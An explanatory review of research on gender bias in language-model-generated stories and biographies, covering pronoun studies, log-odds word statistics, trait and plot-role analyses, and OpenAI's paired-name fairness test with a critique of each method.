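Models don't avoid "they" in every story. In the spring of 2023, Gillespie asked ChatGPT, Google Bard and two modes of Microsoft's Bing for a short biography of someone named Riley who was bullied in high school. The name is common among both girls and boys. Each system wrote about 50 biographies. Riley was "they" in 90 of the 197 biographies, "he" in 43 and "she" in 12, and the other 52 avoided pronouns almost entirely. Bard wrote nearly all of the "he" and "she" biographies, and one of Bing's modes wrote nearly all of those without pronouns. Twice, that mode invented a word, as when Riley "locked Rileyself in the bathroom".

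Gillespie, of Microsoft Research, thinks this is "almost certainly" the result of deliberate intervention. The pattern depended heavily on the request. When the same systems wrote about someone who faces discrimination at work and then goes home to cook, 195 of the 200 protagonists were women. None of the biographies gave gender identity as the reason Riley was bullied, so the pronoun "they" didn't make Riley a non-binary character in any fuller sense.

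Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), in *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, tested 22 models, from GPT-2 to Claude Sonnet 4, with 11 sets of pronouns: "he", "she", "they" and eight sets of neopronouns such as "xe" and "ze". Their index is the average of seven scores between 0 and 1, multiplied by 100.

One of the seven scores measures whether a model keeps using the pronoun from the prompt when it continues a sentence. Three others change only the pronoun in a prompt and compare the sentiment, toxicity and meaning of the continuations. Another checks whether the pronoun in a maths problem affects how often the model answers correctly. The last two are closest to the animal study because their prompts leave gender open. Each prompt begins with a line such as "My friend is a doctor" or "My friend likes running", and the researchers record which pronouns the model uses next.

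For M prompts and G sets of pronouns, let O be the share of a model's pronouns for one prompt that come from one set. Each of these last two scores is

1 − (1/M) × Σ (O − 1/G)²

where the sum runs over all the prompts and all the sets. A model gets a perfect 1 only if it uses every set equally often. Shan and colleagues leave "they" out of this calculation because models use it so often that it would dominate the result. With the ten remaining sets, a model that splits every occupation evenly between "he" and "she" scores 0.6. To score 1, it would have to use neopronouns for 80% of the friends, a target that few people would defend.

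The formula also can't detect a stereotype. A model that always writes "he" for electricians and "she" for receptionists scores 0.1, and so does a model that does the opposite. The pronoun shares are therefore more informative than the index.

No model used a neopronoun unless the prompt contained one. "They" rarely made up more than 30% of the pronouns in responses to prompts about personalities, hobbies and favourite colours, or more than 10% in responses to those about occupations. Claude Sonnet 4 used "she" for 72% of the workers, "he" for 26% and "they" for 2%. These percentages exclude continuations with no pronoun, which Finkley and colleagues would have counted as a fourth category.

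The models did better when the prompt supplied the pronoun, but their accuracy depended on which one it was. The strongest models kept "he", "she" and "they" more than 90% of the time but rarely reached 50% with the harder neopronouns, such as "ae" and "thon". Models sometimes changed the pronoun to match a name. For example, given a sentence about an author called Sophia and "his book", Claude Sonnet 4 changed "his" to "her". Gemini 1.5 Pro left out pronouns in almost half of its continuations, and these counted as failures because the test measures whether a model uses the pronoun a person goes by.

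## The words used for women and men

Counting female and male protagonists doesn't show how a model describes them. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) studied both the counts and the descriptions. They asked three models for workers' biographies and personas (short profiles of invented people), without stating a gender. On average the models wrote about more women than men, but they used different words for the two, even within the same job.

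### Earlier studies of GPT-3 and GPT-4

In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 single sentences from 402 contemporary works of fiction. Each sentence named a main character but contained no "he" or "she". GPT-3 wrote five continuations of each sentence, more than 100,000 in total.

Novelists may put women and men in different situations, so the opening sentences could cause differences between the stories. To control for this, Lucy and Bamman used the fact that GPT-3 sometimes gave the same character different genders on different runs. After the sentence "Douloti understood some and didn't understand some", for example, one continuation called Douloti "he" and another "she". Lucy and Bamman collected 7,334 paired stories with the same opening but a different gender for the character.

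They then used software to group words that tend to occur together into topics. Across all the stories, the family topic was 1.4 percentage points more common when the main character was a woman, and politics was 0.8 points less common. In the paired stories, which had identical openings, the gaps were 0.7 and 0.3 points, so at least half of each overall gap probably came from the opening sentences.

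Lucy and Bamman also compared the verbs and adjectives attached to each character with lists of words about appearance, intellect and power. In the paired stories, women scored higher than men on appearance and lower on power, with no significant difference on intellect. Even in stories that opened with the character doing something powerful, characters who were not men scored lower on power than men did on average across all stories.

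These scores depend on which words are on the lists. The appearance list combined words about beauty with words about sexuality, so it may be better at detecting descriptions of women's looks than men's.

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, avoided this problem by taking the words from the generated texts themselves. They collected 2,700 descriptions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. They then used a statistical test to find the words typical of each group.

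The models described the looks of both women and men, but in different terms. The words typical of women included "delicate", "petite", "beauty" and "grace", while those typical of men included "beard", "jawline", "muscular" and "tall". Almost none of this language is insulting, and software that classifies words as positive or negative labeled none of the words in the main lists as negative.

The study takes its name from markedness, an idea from linguistics. People tend to mention a characteristic when it differs from what they assume by default, which is why "female engineer" is a more common phrase than "male engineer". Cheng and colleagues treated white people and men as the defaults. They also ran a smaller test with stories. Stories about the default groups typically used neutral words like "town" and "shop", while stories about other groups, especially women of colour, used words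 like "determined" and "dreams".

But every prompt in that study named the group, and a model told to describe an Asian woman may reasonably treat the prompt as a request to write about being an Asian woman. Mickel and colleagues wanted to know whether the differences would remain if the prompt gave only an occupation.

### Finding the words typical of one group

Both studies use a statistic from *Fightin' Words*. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) developed it to compare the speeches of American political parties, and their main example was what US senators said about abortion in 1999 and 2000.

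Subtracting one party's rate of using a word from the other's ranks very common words too high, because their rates vary by large amounts just by chance. By this measure, "to" was a leading Democratic word and "the" a leading Republican one. Dividing one rate by the other ranks rare words too high. A word that one party used a few times and the other never used has an infinite ratio, so oddities like "Chinese" and "bankruptcy" fill the top of the list.

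The log-odds ratio with a prior addresses both problems. Suppose a word occurs y₁ times among the n₁ words of the women's biographies and y₂ times among the n₂ words of the men's. The prior works like a piece of ordinary text added to both sides. It has A words in total, and a of them are the word in question. The difference between the groups is

δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

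Each bracket contains the odds of the word, meaning its count divided by the count of all other words. A positive δ means that the word is more typical of women. The uncertainty of δ depends mainly on how often the word occurs:

variance ≈ 1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)

Dividing δ by the square root of the variance gives a z-score. Cheng and colleagues, like Mickel and colleagues, call a word typical of a group if its z-score is above about 1.96.

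Here is an invented example with 20,000 words of biography for each gender and a prior of 10,000 words:

| Word | Women's texts | Men's texts | Prior | δ | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,040 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| mentor | 30 | 10 | 5 | 0.85 | 2.75 |
| violin | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.95 | 1.29 |

For "mentor", the odds are 35/29,965 in the women's texts and 15/29,985 in the men's, so δ is 0.85. The variance is 1/35 + 1/15, or about 0.095, and its square root is 0.31. The z-score is therefore 2.75.

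Ranking words by the difference in counts would put "the" first, with a gap of 40. Ranking them by ratio would put "violin" first, even though a single biography of a violinist could account for all three uses. Only "mentor" passes the threshold of 1.96.

Relying on the z-score still singles out too many words. If the groups did not differ, about one word in twenty would have a z-score outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 by chance, which adds up to many words in a set of biographies with thousands of different ones. The formula also treats every word as an independent draw, but a biography that mentions a violin once is likely to mention it again. The evidence for a word is stronger if it is typical of the same gender in several occupations.

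### Why occupations must be compared separately

Statistics of this kind cannot correct for women and men having different jobs. Suppose a model writes biographies of 90 female and 10 male nurses, and of 10 female and 90 male engineers. The word "patients" appears five times in every nurse's biography and never in an engineer's. It appears 450 times in the women's biographies and 50 times in the men's, so it looks strongly female, although the model describes female and male nurses in the same way.

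Mickel and colleagues therefore compared women and men within each occupation and model. This removes the problem with nurses and engineers, but broad job titles can still hide differences. If a model makes its female doctors paediatricians and its male doctors surgeons, the word "children" will be typical of female doctors. That may well be a stereotype, but it concerns who does which job, not how the model describes people in the same job.

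### How GAS(P) works

Mickel and colleagues applied their method, GAS(P), to 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, using 63 occupations.

They first generated two sets of texts. One set used prompts that didn't state a gender, such as "Describe a [occupation] as if you are writing a biography". The other used the same prompts with "who is a woman", "who is a man" or "who is a non-binary person" added. They collected 100 texts for every combination of prompt, occupation and stated gender, or 37,800 per model.

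The gender-unstated set took more work because they wanted at least 100 women and 100 men for each prompt and occupation, which required about 1,000 texts on average. To limit how many texts they had to generate, they dropped any occupation in which women or men made up less than 10% of a model's texts. This left fewer than 36 of the 63 occupations for each model.

The rule excludes the jobs with the most extreme gender shares. For example, all three models gave every nurse, secretary and receptionist the same gender, so there was nothing to compare. The results on wording therefore apply only to jobs that a model gives to both women and men.

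A program then assigned a gender to each gender-unstated text. It counted words such as "she", "her" and "Mrs." and words such as "he", "his" and "Mr.", and chose the gender whose words appeared more often. Biographies usually concern one person, so this method is less error-prone here than in stories with several characters. The program was correct more than 99.6% of the time on the texts with a stated gender, where the right answer was known.

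That test is easier than the actual task, because a prompt that states a gender makes the model more likely to mention it. The program could not label 19.5% of GPT-3.5's gender-unstated texts, compared with 5.7% for GPT-4o mini and 1.8% for Llama. It also discarded any text that used "they" for the person throughout, unless the text contained a term like "non-binary" or "they/them". Mickel and colleagues found no non-binary workers in GPT-3.5's and Llama's texts, but the program would have missed any that the models didn't explicitly label as non-binary.

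To find the typical words, Mickel and colleagues modified the log-odds method, because the version used by Cheng and colleagues sometimes picked out very common words like "be". They built their prior mostly from a general collection of English texts, with a 15% weight for the generated texts. They chose this weight because, in the word lists for software engineers, it removed common words and names "while maintaining differences related to gender". Choosing the weight this way makes the lists easier to interpret but favours finding gender differences, so the length of the lists is poor evidence of how large the differences are.

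### Comparing the two sets of texts

The next step was to test whether the words typical of women in the gender-unstated texts resembled those typical of women when the prompt asked for a woman. The lists rarely match word for word, so Mickel and colleagues represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. The distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. For two sets of words C and T, they took each word in C, found its nearest word in T, and averaged the distances:

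CH(C, T) = (1/|C|) × Σ min distance(c, t)

The sum runs over the words c in C, and the minimum is over the words t in T. If F and M are the typical words from the texts with a stated woman and a stated man, the Subset Representational Bias Score of a set S is

score(S) = CH(S, F) − CH(S, M)

A negative score means that S is closer to the words for women whose gender the prompt stated. When the prompt did not state the gender, the typical words in GPT-4o mini's texts about engineers included "empowered" and "young" for women, and "startup" and "technical" for men. When the prompt stated the gender, the typical words included "awards" and "underserved" for women, and "venture" and "tackling" for men.

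The women's scores were negative in every occupation and model that Mickel and colleagues could test, and the men's scores were higher. The difference was significant for all three models, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. The differences in wording therefore don't depend on the prompt mentioning gender.

The score is less informative about the size or nature of these differences. It uses only the words that distinguish women from men and leaves out everything the biographies have in common, which may be most of the text. Mickel and colleagues removed pronouns from the lists but not other gendered words, so "female" in one list can match "female" in the other. Such matches have nothing to do with stereotypes but may account for part of the result.

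### What the typical words were

In the last step, Mickel and colleagues used software to sort the typical words from the gender-unstated texts into 1,500 clusters of similar meaning. Of these, 1,346 were at least 50% more common for one gender. Most clusters were bound to lean toward one gender, because every word in them had already passed a test for being typical of women or men.

They focused on clusters that leaned this strongly and appeared in at least three occupations for every model. They counted 30 of these in the main text and 86 in an appendix. Most were typical of women, including clusters about empathy, yoga, passion, inspiration, awards, diversity and advocacy. A cluster with "sports" and "basketball" was typical of men.

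In the first version of the study, Mickel and colleagues sorted the words by hand and checked how the texts used them, for instance that "tie" meant a piece of clothing. Words about caring and appearance were more often typical of women. Family words were more often typical of men, the opposite of what Lucy and Bamman found in GPT-3's stories. Mickel and colleagues suggest that developers may have intervened to counteract the old stereotype, but the difference may also come from the prompts, since one study used biographies of people such as surgeons and the other used continuations of novels.

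The published examples illustrate the difference between prompts that state a gender and prompts that don't. When prompted for a surgeon who is a woman, GPT-3.5 wrote about Dr. Sarah Roberts, who was "breaking barriers as a woman in a male-dominated profession". When prompted only for a surgeon, it wrote in one case about Dr. Sarah Williams. Her biography doesn't discuss her gender, but it still mentions her "compassionate bedside manner" and calls her a trailblazer who inspires others.

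The models also use words from the clusters typical of women to describe men, but less often. When prompted for a male software engineer, Llama generated a text about John Thompson, who has a passion for innovation and is an advocate for science education among underrepresented groups. "Passion" and "advocate" both belong to those clusters.

### When is a difference a stereotype?

Mickel and colleagues treat a difference between women's and men's biographies as a problem only if social scientists have already linked it to a stereotype or another harm. They accept that it could be harmless for "wife" to appear more often in women's biographies and "husband" in men's. They treat the difference in words about empathy as a problem because psychologists have documented a stereotype of women as the more empathetic gender, and they include words about sport for a similar reason.

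They apply the same criterion to words that sound like praise. In their view, "awards" and "prestigious" support the idea that success comes mainly from individual effort, which draws attention away from the obstacles women face. "Diversity" and "advocate" suggest that women are responsible for fixing discrimination at work.

One objection is that almost any result could meet this criterion. If "awards" had been typical of men, a critic could have cited research on the stereotype of men as high achievers. If "advocate" had been typical of men, the critic could have said that the models portray men as leaders. When a pattern and its reverse would both count as harmful, finding either is weak evidence of harm. Researchers could avoid this by listing in advance which words would count as stereotypes, and for which gender.

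Cheng and colleagues found that "independent" was typical of GPT-3.5's descriptions of women and never of its descriptions of men. They argue that mentioning a quality only for people who historically lacked it implies that it is unusual in them. This is plausible, since calling someone "an independent woman" can suggest that most women aren't. But it is a claim about how readers interpret a text, and none of these studies tested readers. Word lists therefore can't establish that such praise entrenches a harmful social hierarchy, as Corvi and colleagues require for a representational harm.

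It is also unclear whether models should describe women and men in the same words. Mickel and colleagues write that they would not expect significant differences to remain if developers had dealt with bias in how models describe people. But *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) counts it as erasure when a system portrays one group with the symbols of a dominant group. If female surgeons face obstacles that male surgeons don't, a model that never mentioned those obstacles would write less accurate biographies, even though its word lists for women and men would be more alike.

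In the first version of their paper, Mickel and colleagues warn that methods for reducing differences between groups can erase the history of inequality, and that nobody should use their scores to "game" equal treatment regardless of context. A score near zero is therefore not always a sensible target.

The evidence is strongest for the words about empathy and sport, which match stereotypes researchers had already documented and recur across occupations and models. The difference in wording is just as real for awards and advocacy, but calling it harmful requires a further argument about its effects.

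Mickel and colleagues also had no biographies by human authors for comparison, so they can't tell whether the models exaggerate the differences in human writing or only repeat them. Lucy and Bamman could compare GPT-3's text with how each novel continued after the opening sentence. The gender differences in GPT-3's topics closely followed those in the books, with a correlation of 0.84.

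## Traits and plot roles: who is caring, who leads, who is the villain

In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) asked models for children's stories about a trait, such as empathy or recklessness, and measured how masculine or feminine the stories were. Studies of word choice usually work in the opposite direction, starting with a character's gender and looking for the words that go with it. The paper's dataset, StereoBias-Stories, contains 148,082 stories from five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and three versions of DeepSeek's R1 with 7, 32 and 70 billion parameters.

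### The traits

The researchers chose 25 traits and three kinds of ending. They used psychological studies to link 12 of these 28 attributes to men and 12 to women, and also labelled each one as positive, neutral or negative:

| | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | leadership, assertiveness, strategic thinking | caring, empathetic, supportive, resilient, intuitive, happy ending |
| Neutral | logic, obligation | sensitivity, communication |
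| Negative | aggressive, manipulative, reckless, tyrannical, overbearing, emotionally suppressed, bad ending | indecisive, gossiping, over-emotional, self-sacrificing |

They linked the other four (guardian, mentorship, neglectful and a neutral ending) to both genders.

Seven of the masculine attributes are negative, compared with four of the feminine ones. A model that merely tended to make unpleasant characters male would therefore match many of these labels.

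Masoudian and colleagues call the labels a "ground truth", but the studies behind them measure different things. Some are about stereotypes, while the source for "reckless" is a review of how much women and men actually differ in risk-taking. The source for "leadership" is a study of men's health behaviour. The researchers linked happy endings to women because people tend to credit women with more positive qualities, a link they admit is indirect.

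### The gender-gap score

The basic prompt asked for a story of one or two paragraphs in words that a three-year-old would understand. The other prompts also named one, two or six attributes and specified that the story should be about humans. No prompt stated a gender.

A program then compared each story with a list of 14,255 gendered words and names. If a story has M masculine and F feminine words,

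gap = M/(M + F) − F/(M + F)

The gap is 1 if all the gendered words are masculine, −1 if they are all feminine, and 0 if there are equal numbers of each.

The invented story about the engineer at the dam has four masculine words ("Daniel", "he", "his" and "him") and two feminine ones, so its gap is 0.33 and it counts as fairly masculine, although a woman saves the valley. The score covers the whole cast and can't show which character has the trait. In one published example, R1-7B wrote a story about gossiping in which a girl and her brother share secrets. Both gossip, so the story is weak evidence of which gender the model associates with gossip.

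### Results by model

The third column below is the average for masculine attributes minus the average for feminine ones, in stories with a single attribute. The last column shows how clearly people and language models rated the requested attribute as coming across.

| Model | Gap with no attribute | Masculine minus feminine attributes | Agreement with stereotypes | Attribute expression (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
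| R1-7B | −0.06 | 0.03 | 51.3% | 2.9 |
| R1-32B | 0.43 | 0.20 | 58.3% | 3.7 |
| R1-70B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 64.5% | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 | 0.18 | 60.5% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.30 | 64.7% | 4.1 |

With no attribute, GPT-4o mini's gap of 0.47 means about 73% of the gendered words were masculine. But when Chen and colleagues asked the same model for stories about workers, most of the protagonists were women.

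Adding a single attribute to the prompt reduced the average gap across the five models from 0.33 to 0.22. Masoudian and colleagues conclude that naming an attribute makes models less biased towards men. But only the prompts with attributes said that the story should be about humans. Without that instruction, a story for a three-year-old could easily be about a bear or a dog, and Finkley and colleagues found that models rarely make such animals female. Some of the reduction may therefore come from replacing animals with people.

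The published figures are also inconsistent. R1-70B's average gap fell by 0.24 when the prompt named one attribute. According to another table, feminine attributes lowered the gap by 0.23 and masculine ones raised it by 0.14, so the two effects nearly cancel out. To produce the overall drop, the remaining attributes, which account for about an eighth of the stories, would have to lower the gap by about 1.6. That is impossible, because even stories with only feminine words would lower it by just 1.39.

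The difference between the results for masculine and feminine attributes is a safer measure, because both groups of prompts asked for human characters and any error in the shared baseline cancels out. By this measure, every model except R1-7B wrote clearly more masculine stories for the masculine attributes than for the feminine ones.

### Agreement with human stereotypes

To calculate the agreement score, Masoudian and colleagues compared each story's gap with the model's average gap when the prompt named no attribute. A story agrees with the stereotype if its gap is above that average when the attribute is masculine, or below it when the attribute is feminine.

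A model that ignored the attributes would score about 50% overall, but it could score 70% on masculine attributes and 30% on feminine ones if 70% of all its stories were above the average. The two scores therefore need to be read together. GPT-4o scored 67.7% on masculine attributes and 61.5% on feminine ones, so about 68% of its stories about masculine attributes were above the average, compared with about 38% of those about feminine attributes.

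How often stories matched the stereotype varied widely between traits. GPT-4o's stories matched it 95% of the time for "reckless", 87% for "empathetic" and 78% for "caring", but only 47% for "leadership" and 31% for "assertiveness". Its stories about assertiveness were no more likely to be above the average than its stories about being supportive. For leadership, GPT-4o mini's stories matched the stereotype only 28% of the time, compared with 71% and 67% for the two larger DeepSeek models.

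Whether a trait is admirable seems to strongly affect how much the models associate it with men. In stories that combined attributes of the same sentiment, negative masculine attributes raised the gap by 0.25 on average, while positive ones lowered it by 0.10. The models associated men with tyranny and recklessness much more than with leadership and strategy.

### Do larger models stereotype more?

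Among the DeepSeek models, agreement rose with size. Masoudian and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98, but it is based on only three models. Three pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in eight. The models also differ in more than size, since DeepSeek built the two smaller ones on Alibaba's Qwen and the largest on Meta's Llama.

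Larger models may also be better at following the prompt. When asked for a story about neglect, R1-70B wrote about a girl who carefully picks flowers and gives them to a friend. A story that leaves out the requested trait can't show which gender the model associates with it. The five models rank in the same order on attribute expression as on agreement, so the smaller models may have the same stereotypes but express the traits too weakly for the stereotypes to show.

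### The chance of a gender and the chance of a trait

The proportion of caring characters who are women is different from the proportion of women who are caring. Suppose two models each write 1,000 stories, and a reader records whether each protagonist is caring. These counts are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 800 | 200 |
| Caring women | 240 | 120 |
| Men | 200 | 800 |
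| Caring men | 60 | 240 |
| Share of caring protagonists who are women | 80% | 33% |
| Share of women who are caring | 30% | 60% |
| Share of men who are caring | 30% | 30% |

Most of Model A's caring protagonists are women, but only because most of its protagonists are women. It describes women and men as caring equally often. Model B makes women caring twice as often as men, yet most of its caring protagonists are men. Bayes' rule connects the two proportions:

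P(woman | caring) / P(man | caring) = [P(caring | woman) / P(caring | man)] × [P(woman) / P(man)]

For Model B, this is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, or one caring woman for every two caring men. The 0.25 is the ratio of women to men among all protagonists. A study that starts from traits needs a good estimate of that ratio, so the missing instruction about humans matters.

Even with a good estimate, Bayes' rule can't turn the results for requested traits into the chance that a female character is caring. That calculation needs data on traits that appear in stories unrequested, and putting the word "caring" in a prompt may change how often a model makes the character female. Measuring that chance requires a separate experiment in which the prompt states a gender.

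Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Once Upon a Bias*, but stated the gender of the child hearing the story instead of the protagonist's. They analysed 62,873 bedtime stories for daughters and sons by 16 models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma, GPT and Claude families. They counted words about agency (the pursuit of goals) and communion (warmth and connection with others).

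Stories for sons contained 8.5% more agency words and 6.7% fewer communion words than stories for daughters. The balance between the two shifted in the same direction in all 15 models with enough usable stories, although the shift was too small to be conclusive for Mistral 7B. The differences are small within any one story. Agency words appeared about 35 times per 1,000 words in stories for sons and 32 times in stories for daughters, a difference of less than half a word in a 150-word story.

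In one study, words for high assertiveness were 18.9% more common in stories for sons, but in another, GPT-4o's stories about assertiveness were no more masculine than its stories about being supportive. The studies used different prompts and mostly different models, but their results show why evidence of how gender in a prompt affects the traits in a story shouldn't be used as evidence of how traits in a prompt affect gender in a story, or vice versa.

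### Reading fifteen stories closely

Neither of these studies records what happens in the plot. *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories*, by Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025), is a literary analysis of just 15 stories, five each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. It does not specify the model versions.

Their prompt drew on Vladimir Propp, who studied the structure of Russian folktales in the 1920s and identified seven types of character: the hero, the villain, the helper, the donor (who gives the hero something useful), the dispatcher (who sends the hero on the quest), the false hero, and the princess with her father. In Propp's scheme, the hero is a man who wins the princess.

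Raffini and colleagues reduced these to five roles with neutral names: main character, villain, helper, desired character and dispatcher. They asked for a story of about 500 words containing all five. The plot had to follow the five phases of Freytag's pyramid, a model of dramatic structure: an introduction, rising complications, a climax, a fall or return, and a final outcome called the catastrophe. The prompt did not specify the setting or the characters' genders.

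For each story, the researchers filled in a form about how well it followed the prompt, the characters' features and any gender biases. They then analysed each character's gender, looks, personality and actions, and how the characters affected one another in the plot. These are the genders by role:

| Role | Male | Female | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main character | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| Villain | 100% | 0% | 0% |
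| Helper | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Desired character | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Dispatcher | 62% | 38% | 0% |

The protagonists were mostly women, but 61% of all characters were male, including every villain. Counting only protagonists would therefore make these models seem to favour women. The average for main characters also combines very different results, since Gemini and Claude always chose a woman and ChatGPT did so only once.

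The plots often gave men the decisive role even when a woman was the main character. In one of Gemini's stories, the heroine flees the villain until the man cast as the desired character saves her. In another, a ship's captain tries to save a man and fails. Claude's heroines protect places such as a library or lighthouse, or documents that expose a crime, but a man usually steps in when the conflict becomes physical.

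ChatGPT wrote four stories with a male hero, and in two of them he rescues a woman. One of these women denies that he saved her, telling him, "You only broke the cage." Counting pronouns would not detect either the rescue or her objection.

Female helpers mostly advised, warned and supported the main character, while male helpers also planned, fought and sacrificed themselves. The stories often described women as graceful or slim, and men as imposing, scarred or physically damaged.

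### Counting compared with close reading

Fifteen stories are enough to show that a pattern can occur, but not how common it is. If one villain in six were a woman, there would still be a 6% chance of getting 15 male villains in a row. The uncertainty is greater than this suggests, because stories from the same model resemble each other. All of Gemini's heroines were called Elara, and all of Claude's plots were similar crime stories. Masoudian and colleagues have thousands of stories and can detect much smaller differences, but a larger sample wouldn't fix the problem with their baseline prompt.

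Two readers may disagree about who counts as a helper or whether a rescue is stereotypical, while a word-counting program gives the same result every time. Raffini and colleagues don't report how often their readers agreed. Agreement matters especially for Claude's stories, because the researchers moved some characters to roles that seemed to fit them better. They also write that the one desired character who was an object appeared in a ChatGPT story, but their table lists it under Gemini. With so few stories, one such mistake can change a role's percentages by about seven points.

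Some of their interpretations are also hard to test. They treat a man saving a woman as a stereotype, but when the captain fails to save a man, they suggest the failure shows how difficult the bias is to overturn. A clearer test would define in advance what counts as a successful rescue and who carries it out.

Readers can agree on fairly subtle features of a story. Three reviewers for Muthukumarana and colleagues judged which story in each of 50 pairs placed more emphasis on qualities such as agency and communion. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was between 0.76 and 0.80 for four of the five qualities.

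Word counts correlated with the reviewers' judgements at 0.67 for communion but only 0.25 for agency. A story can easily contain words like "strong" and "brave" without its heroine making any important decisions. This supports the case for close reading, since many of the patterns that Raffini and colleagues found concern who acts and who needs help.

Both approaches lack a good reference distribution. There is no census of character traits to compare with a model's output, as In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot* points out. Human fiction is one alternative. *Archetypes and gender in fiction* (Beauregard, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) found that female characters tend more towards heroes and adventurers, and male characters more towards fools, outcasts and brutes. Models that write heroines and male villains may therefore be repeating a pattern in human stories.

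*Experimental Narratives* (2023) made a better comparison by giving people and models the same task, which was to write a story about a human who creates an artificial human. In 35% of the 80 stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a man created a woman, as in the myth of Pygmalion. The artificial human was male in similar shares of the models' stories (22.5%) and people's stories (26.8%).

The prompt can also determine which roles appear. Raffini and colleagues asked for a villain, a desired character and a climax, which makes a rescue more likely. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) found little suspense or conflict in stories by GPT-4o mini. People who ask for an ordinary story may therefore see far fewer male villains and rescuers than these 15 stories suggest.

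Software can now label roles in many more stories than people could read. For *CroCoSyn*, Escouflaire (2026) had small Llama 3 and Mistral models write 25,920 film synopses in English and French. Llama 3 then listed the relationships between characters and each character's gender, traits and role, such as antagonist. Escouflaire has not yet published the gender split among antagonists or a check of the labels against human readers' judgments. The list of relationships records who is whose friend, enemy or employer, but not who saves whom.

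## When the user's name changes the story

ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the model may receive the name Ashley or Brian along with a request as short as "Write a story." In October 2024, Eloundou and colleagues published OpenAI's test of how users' names affected its models' answers. They had a model answer real ChatGPT requests twice, once as if the user had a typically female name and once with a typically male one. A language model then judged whether the difference between the two answers reflected a harmful stereotype.

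The researchers tested six OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, on 66 tasks in nine domains. OpenAI has since released several newer generations, so the results describe older models.

### Why the test uses pairs

Women and men may ask a chatbot for different things. If women asked for more bedtime stories and men for more thrillers, their stories would have different heroes even if the model ignored names. Having the model answer the same request under a woman's name and a man's name removes this problem, because only the name and chance can then make the answers differ.

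Social scientists have long used this design to study discrimination. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) places name tests of language models in this tradition and cites a 2004 study in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls from employers than similar ones with Black-sounding names.

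A name can also change a language model's response when it belongs to someone mentioned in the request. Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* describes a test in which a user asks GPT-4 what to pay for a used bicycle. The model suggested $150 if the seller had a white-sounding name and $75 if the seller had a Black-sounding one, so the second seller would get less money. In OpenAI's test, the name belongs to the user and is usually irrelevant to the request, whereas the child's gender was part of the request for the bedtime stories that Muthukumarana and colleagues studied.

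Names differ in frequency as well as gender, and a rarer name is more likely to be split into several tokens. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* cites earlier research suggesting that a name's frequency and its number of tokens could each contribute to a model's bias. If the female names on a list were rarer than the male names, a model might respond to them differently for reasons unrelated to gender. Using many names averages out the quirks of individual names, but it doesn't correct for one gender's names being rarer overall.

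### The net stereotype rate

In one example from Eloundou and colleagues, the user asks for five simple projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. An older version of ChatGPT gave a user called Jessica projects for young children and a user called William projects in electronics.

As with the career advice for John and Mary, a single pair like this could be luck.

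Suppose that women get the education answer 70% of the time and men get it 50% of the time. If the model generates the two answers independently, there are four possible results:

| | Man gets education (50%) | Man gets engineering (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Woman gets education (70%) | 35%, same answer | 35%, matches the stereotype |
| Woman gets engineering (30%) | 15%, reverses the stereotype | 15%, same answer |

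The forward rate is the share of pairs that match the stereotype, here 35%. The reverse rate is the share in which the woman got the stereotypically male answer and the man got the stereotypically female one, here 15%. The net rate is the forward rate minus the reverse rate, or 20 percentage points.

If women and men both get the education answer half the time, the forward and reverse rates are both 25% and the net rate is zero. One pair in four still looks like the case of Jessica and William, even though the name has no influence on the answer.

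For a request with two possible answers, let f be the share of women who get the education answer and m the share of men. Then

net rate = f(1 − m) − m(1 − f) = f − m

The net rate is therefore the difference between the two shares, which is what the test is meant to measure. This let Eloundou and colleagues estimate the average difference from one pair of answers to each of a very large number of requests. They didn't need to generate hundreds of answers to every request to estimate f and m separately.

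A model can have a net rate of zero and still produce stereotypes. The rate would be zero if the model gave everyone the engineering answer. It would also be zero if the model made every surgeon in its stories a man and every nurse a woman, as long as it did this whether the user was named Jessica or William.

The average can also hide opposite effects. If names made answers more stereotypical in requests about cooking and less so in requests about money, the two effects could cancel out. Separate rates for each of the 66 tasks make this easier to notice, although effects could still cancel out within a task.

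### Keeping the names from the judge

The judge was GPT-4o, which OpenAI calls a "language model research assistant". It saw the request and two answers labelled A and B, without the names, and chose one of three verdicts: giving A to women and B to men would be a harmful stereotype, the opposite would be, or neither would be. The researchers counted the pair towards the forward rate if the assignment judged harmful matched the names they had actually used, and towards the reverse rate if it was the opposite.

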